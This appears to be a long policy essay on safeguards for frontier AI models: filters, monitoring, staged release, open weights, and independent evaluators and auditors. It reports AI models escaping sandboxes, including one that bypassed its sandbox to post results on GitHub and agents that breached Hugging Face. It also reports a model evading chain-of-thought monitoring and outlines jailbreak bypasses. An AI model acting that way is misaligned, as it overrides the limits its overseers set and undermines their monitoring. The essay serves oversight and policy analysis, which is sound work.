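| Restricted features | Use of risky tools, such as unsupervised hacking software | Users connect the model to their own tools | Users can add any tool |
| Rate limits | Mass trial and error, and large-scale copying of answers | Attackers spread the work over many accounts | No effect |
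| Monitoring | Patterns that no single request reveals | Missed signals or slow review | The developer sees nothing |
| Incident response | Further harm after someone notices a problem | Late discovery or a slow decision | The developer can't switch off copies |
| Protection of the weights | Theft of the model | Insiders and skilled intruders | Nothing left to protect |

Refusal training changes the model itself. A filter, or classifier, is a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads the request, the answer or both, and can block an answer the model would otherwise have given. Both safeguards can fail on the same request. For example, a user's false claim that a request is for a university course might lead the model to help and the filter to classify the request as harmless.

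Monitoring can catch misuse that a filter misses because the filter checks only one request at a time. OpenAI says that a second model trained on the first model's ordinary coding answers may pick up skills that also work for attacks, even if each answer is harmless. A warning sign may be a group of accounts that together send a huge number of similar questions. After a release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across accounts, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

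Identity checks can also widen access. OpenAI offers stronger abilities to vetted security specialists through its Daybreak programme, and to life scientists through its Rosalind programme. Without such checks, a developer must either refuse a hospital's security team or help a criminal who claims to be part of one.

### What a 99% filter achieves

Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it stops 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one gets through. To reduce that chance to 5%, the filter would have to stop about 99.983% of attempts.

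A second layer helps if it catches attempts that the first one misses. If it stops 90% of them, the chance that at least one of the 300 succeeds falls to 26%. If it stops only half, because the same tricks work on both layers, the chance is still 78%.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose the filter stops 99% of disguises every time and never stops the other 1%. Someone who picks one disguise at random and sticks to it has a 1% chance of success, however often they try. Someone who tries 300 different ones has a 95% chance of finding one that works. They can then keep using it, and may post it online for others.

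Other layers can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and the developer closes an account after ten, the attacker has just under a 10% chance of getting through with that account and needs 30 accounts to make 300 attempts. Identity checks make those accounts harder to obtain. A 99% filter with strict account controls may therefore protect better than a 99.9% filter that anyone can try to get past as many times as they like.

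The filter also blocks some legitimate requests. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 100 million legitimate requests a day, it blocks 100,000 of them. If there are also 100 harmful requests a day, the filter catches 99, so only about one blocked request in a thousand is harmful. Reviewing each blocked request for five minutes would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days.

This is a good reason to check suspicious activity in steps. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes such a system for training and internal use. Activation probes, which read patterns inside the model, flag suspicious activity first. A reviewer model then examines the reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent can read the full transcript before deciding whether a person needs to step in. In the example above, a second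 check that dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real cases would leave people about 1,000 false alarms and 94 real cases to review each day.

### Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two levels of safeguards, deliberately accepting many false alarms. It describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as configurations of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

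*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" catches more of the harmful requests that look nearly innocent. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only harmless requests inside the margin. Users noticed that the filters were blocking harmless requests. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Fortune (2026) reported.

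Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The controls required Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

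The government's haste was understandable, since only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. But Anthropic's tests suggest that this bypass added little danger. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others could check it by giving those models the same task.

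Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Order 14409 gives the government no power to block a release, but the export controls had much the same effect for 19 days.

When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which makes a false alarm less disruptive than a flat refusal. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these switches for biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about lab results or symptoms should see far fewer interruptions. A reviewer would need to see how many harmful requests the old and new filters each stopped to know whether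 the update also weakened protection.

Under one of the launch safeguards, the models would recognise requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, cites a Wired report that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the limit visible. Hiding a safeguard has a security benefit, because attackers learn less from a failed attempt if they can't tell that it failed. But an honest researcher may waste weeks on deliberately poor advice, and outside testers may mistake the safeguard for a lack of ability. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of restriction.

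Anthropic kept the two-level approach for its next release, on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again describes one model with different safeguards. Later that month, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached one chemical and biological threshold but not the next. Under a tiered policy, such a model needs the safeguards for the threshold it has reached but not the stronger ones for the next. If a developer slightly underestimates the model's ability, the developer could therefore give it safeguards meant for a weaker one. Developers can reduce this risk by applying the stronger safeguards to the requests closest to the upper threshold, even before the model has clearly reached it.

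### Testing the safeguards

Testers switch off a model's safeguards when they want to measure its capabilities. To test the safeguards themselves, they leave them on, assume the model has the dangerous ability, and try to get the model to use it. They are looking for the weakest point, which an average score can hide. For example, a filter that stops every attack in English but none in a rarer language may still have an excellent average if most of the test is in English.

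A fixed list of old attacks helps catch faults that have returned but is a poor guide to new attacks. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the Amazon technique is evidence that the company closed one gap, but an attacker would look for another. OpenAI's test of whether attackers could recover its models' hidden reasoning was more demanding because the automated attackers adapted to the defences. But if the 0.2% success rate against GPT-6.2 Astra applied independently to each attempt, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

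Testers should also record how much skill and time each bypass took, and how much it unlocked. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. Minor ones reach only the safety margin, narrow ones unlock a particular harmful behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. A universal jailbreak that takes an expert two months may worry a developer less than a narrow one that a beginner can copy in a minute. The same testers should also send ordinary requests to measure false alarms.

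OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded Hugging Face incident through it. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after escaping. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the system after studying the same incident.

The real escape on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot, is better evidence. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. But 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the activity. The company's August rule allowed 30 minutes, so the response appears to have been much slower than intended.

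OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails, which is the right default. But the system can't shorten the time people take to decide, so a drill should measure the whole delay, from the model's first bad action to its last.

### From the laboratory to the public

In a staged release, the developer gives a model more users and more access in steps, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. OpenAI's account of 18 November 2026 describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model advances. The table adds a stage for selected partners, based on programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak, and the evidence it lists for that stage is a suggestion.

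| Stage | Users and access | Evidence due before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Strong models have tried to break out and failed |
| Internal deployment | Employees doing real work, with access to the internet and company systems | Tests of alignment and monitorability, and working filters for cyber and biological misuse |
| Selected partners | Vetted organisations with a stated purpose | Capability results without safeguards, checks on each partner's security, and a tested way to cut off access |
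| Public release | Individuals and organisations generally | New attacks on the safeguards, outside tests of the most capable models, and a review of alerts from internal use |

OpenAI changes its protections as a model moves from research to use by employees. During research, it does not yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Employees can't do much real work with a fully isolated model, so when they start using it, OpenAI depends more on alignment, filters and monitoring. Before giving employees the model, OpenAI runs tests that include replaying records of past work in Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model would behave. Staff who use Codex must by default run a check that sends potentially risky actions back to them.

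Partners can start fixing their own systems before attackers get similar abilities, which is also the purpose of "trusted partner" access under Order 14409. They are less useful for finding out how criminals will behave, because the developer chose them for being trustworthy. They may also have a version with fewer safeguards, so a careless partner can be a serious security risk.

Early stages are also too small to reveal rare failures. If a million monitored uses produce no serious incident, the true rate is probably below about three in a million. At 100 million uses a day, there could still be up to about 300 incidents daily. A developer could increase use tenfold at a time and stay at each level long enough to look for problems. If it went straight from a few partners to everyone, it would discover many of the failures only at full scale.

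OpenAI explains its tests more clearly than the standard a model has to meet. It describes weighing whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access, but gives no general threshold for passing. It says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgments, which leaves open how often the group does so. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the same day it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders could not examine the published results before the release.

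### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that takes effect only at public release does not cover the period when employees are already using the model. OpenAI describes an experimental model, built to work alone for long periods, that often looked for ways out of its sandbox. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model got around the sandbox and posted the results on GitHub.

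The conflicting instructions partly explain where the model posted its results, but not why it bypassed the sandbox to do so. It affected a public website even though it had never been on sale. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, OpenAI paused internal deployment because of incidents like this, fixed the weaknesses and resumed on a limited basis.

Such cases may become more common. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some of the companies' next models may never reach the public. Anthropic responded that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risk. Doing so keeps out criminals who would use a public service, but the model may still have access to company secrets and the code for training its successor, and far fewer outsiders can find its faults.

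OpenAI now uses the same kinds of cyber and biological filters on internal models as on public ones, and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. These are sensible rules for a regulator to copy, although filters designed to catch malicious users may miss a model that acts badly on its own. Monitoring may also get harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests.

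A legal rule could apply once a model leaves the isolated research environment. It should also apply when a model runs more than a set number of agents or gains powerful permissions, because the first trigger alone would miss some very large projects. OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, and counts this as research. Before any of these happens, the developer could file a short notice of what the model can access, how much of its activity the monitors cover and who can stop it. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk are useful, but one could arrive months after a model had started work.

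### Open weights

Filters, identity checks, rate limits and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so people who download published weights can run the model without these safeguards. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can train the model further until it stops refusing, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

The release decision should therefore depend on what the model could do after a determined attacker had modified it. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss this way, training it as a malicious user might to see whether it could reach High capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI cites this as a case where outside assessors can be most useful by reviewing the method, because repeating the training takes a lot of resources.

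Even a careful estimate can become outdated. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone finds a cheap way to push a published model over a danger threshold. The chance over five years is 41%. The developer of a hosted model could respond to the first such discovery, but the publisher of open weights has to allow for all five years before release. A wide margin below the threshold is therefore more important for open weights than for a model behind an API.

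Open weights let outsiders study a model closely, let hospitals run it without sending patient data to another company, and let users keep it when its maker withdraws the hosted version, which Fable 5's users could not do in June. For a model well below any dangerous level, these benefits will often justify publishing the weights. If equally capable weights are already public, one more release may add little risk, though small increases in capability can add up over a series of releases.

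A developer could first offer the model through an API for a few months, when it might discover surprising abilities or misuse while it can still withdraw the model. API access would not test what happens when users retrain the weights, so the adversarial training would still be necessary.

### Tightening, withdrawing and retesting

Anthropic's dispute with the government was harder to resolve because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before someone acts. Anthropic has since proposed judging each jailbreak by four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the framework.

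A score is most useful if the response is settled in advance. These rules are one possibility.

| Event | First response | Before restoring access |
|---|---|---|
| A bypass that adds nothing beyond weaker public models | Repair it in the normal order of work | Test the technique and close variants |
| A narrow bypass that gives real help with an attack | Block it and restrict the affected feature | Have people who did not write the fix attack it |
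| A universal bypass, or a serious attack in progress | Send the risky subjects to a weaker model, or withdraw the model | Repeat the full safeguard test with an outside tester |
| A monitor that misses a serious incident | Reduce the model's permissions and number of agents | Show that the monitor catches new, unannounced test cases |
| Theft of the weights | Secure the remaining systems and warn the authorities | Reassess the risk as if the weights were public |

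Withdrawal is easier if the developer has prepared for it. A company that can disable one feature, or cut off access for one group of customers or one country, is less likely to have to switch off everything, as Anthropic did in June. It also needs an older model ready to take over, particularly if hospitals or other essential services depend on the new one. Otherwise, the harm from a sudden shutdown would be a reason to leave a dangerous model in use.

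Developers should repeat safeguard tests before admitting a much larger group of users and after any change to the model, its tools or its safeguards. An update can undo protection that used to work. While preparing GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that its models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. thezvi credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but says the problem was only partly mitigated.

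OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the evidence for its risk assessments. Under the framework, assessments "may" take place throughout a model's life, including after deployment, which is weaker than a duty to repeat them. New attack methods can weaken a safeguard even if the model hasn't changed, so a regulator could instead make each clearance expire, perhaps after three months. The developer would then have to test again even if nobody had reported a bypass.

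## Who carries out the reviews

Developers still run most of the tests on their own models, and they choose most of the outsiders who check the results. The alternatives are a government institute, a security agency, a licensed private auditor and an evaluator embedded in the company. The table compares how developers and these four alternatives work now, or would probably work if nobody has tried them.

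| Reviewer | Competence | Access | Independence | Speed | Secrecy | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High | Complete | None | Hours to days | Publishes what it chooses | Can stop a run or release at once |
| Government institute | High if it can afford specialists | Whatever developers agree to | Free of the company, exposed to politics | Days to weeks | Can keep secrets and publish summaries | None in the US or UK |
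| Security agency | High in hacking, lower elsewhere | Whatever developers agree to, plus intelligence about attackers | Free of the company, but has its own uses for hacking tools | Up to a month | Almost everything stays secret | None under Order 14409 |
| Licensed auditor | Good on procedures, mostly untested on models | Set by law or contract | Weak if the client chooses and pays | Months | Private file, public opinion | Can refuse a clean report |
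| Embedded evaluator | High, but very few people | The widest of any outsider | Depends on the contract | Continuous | Publishes after redactions | Can go public |

The developer does best on competence, access, speed and power, so it makes sense to leave it with much of the testing. But it profits when its system passes, and it can miss problems because the people checking a system often think like the people who built it. METR and Redwood Research each found the weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring with one employee working for three weeks. OpenAI has far more staff than either organisation, so it probably didn't miss them for lack of people.

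A regime can combine several reviewers. The developer could run inexpensive tests on every version, and a government institute could repeat the most important ones. An embedded evaluator could follow training and internal use, while an auditor checks that the controls work. A security agency could help with hacking tests and with protecting the model weights. But each reviewer would need enough people and access to do its part, and most currently don't have both.

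### The American and British institutes

The US testing centre in the Commerce Department is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If a specialist costs $400,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 25 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

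CAISSI also has no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and attention. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI, so it is hard to tell how much the arrangement has changed.

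The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. The halt in publishing may matter more than who the centre reports to, because CAISSI can't block a release and its influence depends heavily on other people knowing what it found.

Britain's AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's. It publishes detailed results, even about the incidents its own testing caused. But it too relies on developers' cooperation, and it had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

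The US government reportedly asked in September 2026 for models to be tested in the United States first. Any such request did not exclude AISI from pre-release testing, since it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release in November. But it could delay AISI's work. If an American test took 30 days and the British one had to wait, AISI might receive a model after the company had fixed its launch date.

CAISSI's budget is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests putting its funding into a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, because a president can't easily veto such a bill. Congress could also require CAISSI to publish, since more money alone would not guarantee that it does.

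### The NSA's double role

The Federation of American Scientists objects to Order 14409 because the NSA director both sets and applies the secret standard, and no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. AISI's hardest simulation had a router fault that helped the models. A secret benchmark could have a similar fault that only its builders could notice.

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones, so a model that is very good at hacking is both a threat and a possible tool to the agency. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision, but the process is secret, so there might not be any even if it had.

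The Federation would have the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a national security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services.

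It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners". Outsiders currently cannot judge whether a company deserved to be chosen.

The proposal would make the assessors independent of developers, but less independent of the NSA. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and the Federation counts their working relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would help the assessors start quickly, but might also make them reluctant to say that the NSA got something wrong. Requiring them to report any disagreement to Congress would help.

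### Private auditors in state law

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures, such as whether staff respond to alerts in time, than to checking individual models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about eleven weeks apart, and at that pace about five models would come out between audits.

California's SB 813 would give private reviewers a bigger role. In the version introduced in 2025, the state attorney general would approve private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. These bodies would set safety requirements and certify the developers or models that met them. A certified developer would have a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

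California's AB 1405 would require anyone who carries out an AI audit under state law to enrol with a state agency first, and it would give the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Like a public register, enrolment would help people find out who the auditors are, but it would not test their competence as accountancy exams do.

None of these measures would quickly produce more people who can do the work. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The six companies that signed the White House Accord all need external auditors by the end of December. Large accounting and consulting firms have plenty of staff who can check whether a log is complete or a committee met on schedule, but far fewer people know how to tell whether a model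 is hiding its reasoning.

### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment during training and in finished models. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

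Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR such access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it may share details when the stakes justify it. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

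Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. At the middle level, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR has the highest level, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those at the middle level. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

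OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader test of monitoring is still under discussion |
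| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |

This is much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI first, which could easily discourage employees from reporting problems.

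Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired also see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may well hold a grudge, but they were closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation and know what access outsiders needed. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The four studies are useful, and OpenAI wasn't legally required to allow them, but thezvi points out that none of them examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which comes first in Amodei's description of the job.

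Anthropic admits that the comparison with bank supervision is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order changes, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners mostly keep theirs confidential. Even legal powers don't guarantee a good outcome. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

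Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

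METR's record is some evidence that these ties have not made it timid. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim of very low risk. The objection about authority is harder to answer under a voluntary scheme, because a company can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. A federal law of the kind Amodei now wants could prevent that.

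The shortage of reviewers is also serious. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six evaluators each reading 100 transcripts a day would need about 235 working days to read the roughly 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's first search for breaches.

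Evaluators therefore have to use AI to read most of the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and acknowledged that their AI agents had much worse judgement than people. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A larger team could at least check more of that output by hand.

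### Choosing and paying the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the team. A company can have good reasons for this, such as keeping out a rival's consultant, but the same power lets it avoid the toughest reviewers.

Private choice of auditors is especially risky if the company can also decide which reports to publish. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of clearing a dangerous model. If the company quietly hires three auditors and publishes only the most favorable report, the chance of getting at least one clean report rises to 49%, provided the auditors' errors are independent. Requiring the company to register each review before it starts would make it much harder to hide unfavorable reports.

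Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A possible future deal can create a conflict too, because an evaluator that hopes to be bought may hesitate to embarrass the buyer. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

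It would be better for a public body to assign reviewers from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers. A developer could object to a reviewer for a stated reason but couldn't pick the replacement. A levy of $20 million a year on each of the Accord's six signatories would raise $120 million, or 12 times CAISSI's budget. The body that keeps the list would then be the weak point, because the industry would have a strong incentive to influence it.

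### What reviewers may publish

Reuters reported that, before METR's team moved in, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Under the terms they eventually agreed, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted text.

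Redactions can still remove much of the evidence behind a review. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other companies speed up their AI development. METR was able to publish a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least lets readers see where they have to take METR's word.

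This requires a lot of trust, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" when there are no settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk. A financial auditor applies accounting rules that other accountants know and can criticise, whereas an AI evaluator often has to invent the method as well as apply it. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't find faults in the method or improve it.

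Some information does need to stay secret, such as a working way to escape a sandbox. For commercial secrets, a reasonable compromise would be to let a second evaluator read the full version immediately and to publish it after a fixed delay, since details of a training method probably lose much of their commercial value within a year.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule on interviews is stricter, because Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

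*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, and security researchers commonly allow about 90 days. The case for delay is weaker when assessors find that a model deceives its users, because people who already rely on the model could act on the warning. In both cases, the agreement should set a deadline so that a slow repair can't postpone the report indefinitely.

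### Liability for a missed danger

Making reviewers pay for every disaster they miss would probably drive them out of business, even if it made them more careful. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million to review a model and has a 1% chance of missing a fault that causes $1 billion in damage. The expected cost is $10 million, five times the fee. Auditors would refuse the work or fail every model that carried any risk.

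Without liability, a careless auditor would lose only its reputation. The best compromise is probably to hold auditors liable for negligence, such as skipping an agreed test or hiding a finding, up to an amount they can insure. The developer would remain liable for the harm itself. An auditor that did competent work and still missed something would not have to pay, which is fair given how weak the methods are.

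The original SB 813 would protect the developer instead. Because a certificate might defeat a large lawsuit, it could be worth far more than the auditor's fee, and developers would have a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. Supporters could reply that companies need some reward for undergoing a demanding review. A narrower defence might provide that reward without leaving victims to bear the loss. For example, the company could lose the defence if it withheld evidence or changed the model after certification.

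Government testers are usually much harder to sue, so their accountability has to come from publishing their reasons and answering legislators' questions. However, a company might sue embedded evaluators for disclosing too much. A law could protect evaluators who warn a regulator in good faith about a serious danger, even if their contract forbids it.

### Using another country's results

A developer that sells its model in many countries could face the same tests in each. Suppose five governments each want eight days with a model. They would need 40 days if they tested it one after another. If one government ran the full tests and the other four then all spent the same day repeating a sample of them, the process would take nine days.

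Chemical regulators already do something similar. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have accepted each other's safety test data if the laboratory followed agreed methods, but each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. The same arrangement would work for AI. If a model broke into a simulated network in 12 of 12 attempts during a test in London, the result should be just as useful to regulators in Brussels, but the EU and Britain could disagree about whether to allow the model's release.

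For this to work, the second government would need to know that the first had tested the same model, which a digital fingerprint of the weights could show. The second government would also need the complete records, the computing budget and a list of the active safeguards, because any of these can change the result. Tests of manipulation might need to be repeated in local languages. A classified benchmark like the one under Order 14409 would be hard to share with anyone except close allies.

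*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a first step that needs no treaty, in which companies would agree on common methods for running public benchmarks and co-sign a joint report. They could also give their private tests to an outside organisation, which would run them on several companies' models and share the results without revealing the questions. The precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published crash ratings for new cars since 1997 and in which manufacturers take part even though the tests are voluntary. The comparison works less well for dangerous abilities, because a car maker can advertise a good rating, while a developer gains little from advertising that its model is bad at making viruses.

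If every country relied on the same institute, they would all share its mistakes. Governments could therefore treat good and bad results differently. If one institute found a dangerous ability, the others would have to impose precautions or explain publicly why they disagreed. If it found nothing, they could shorten their tests but would still try at least one method the first institute hadn't used. Governments would also have to agree in advance which institute tests first, or developers would go to the most lenient one.

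## What standards a review applies

Two governments can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether to allow a release, because the results don't determine how much risk is acceptable. People who say that a model "meets the standard" may mean that the testers did their work properly, that the developer kept to its own policy, or that the remaining risk is low enough. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

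### One model, three standards

Suppose a company builds a model called Heron. Testers switch off its safeguards, give it good tools and a realistic computing budget, run enough trials and read every record. They conclude that Heron could help a beginner make a known biological weapon. An outside laboratory repeats the work and gets the same result, so the test was sound.

The company's policy allows it to release such a model if the safeguards stop at least 95% of the people who seriously try to misuse it. In trials with skilled attackers, the safeguards stop 97%. An auditor confirms this figure and checks that the right executives signed the decision, so the company has followed its policy.

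A public health agency then estimates the residual risk. It expects 400 people a year to seriously try to get help with such a weapon, and the safeguards would fail against 3% of them, or 12 people. If Heron's help gives each of the 12 a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack they couldn't have managed otherwise, the yearly chance of an attack is about 1.2%. That is about 120 times the limit for a country that accepts a yearly chance of at most 1 in 10,000. To meet that limit by filtering alone, the safeguards would have to stop 99.975% of attempts, far more than the 95% in the company's policy.

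Although nobody in this example cheated or made a mistake, the company chose a figure that was too low, and neither the laboratory nor the auditor had the job of questioning it.

Under existing American rules, the standard is mostly whether a company followed its own policy, and even this is hard to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The EU's Code of Practice does require a decision about whether the risk is acceptable, but the developer makes that decision.

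### Four ways to define acceptable risk

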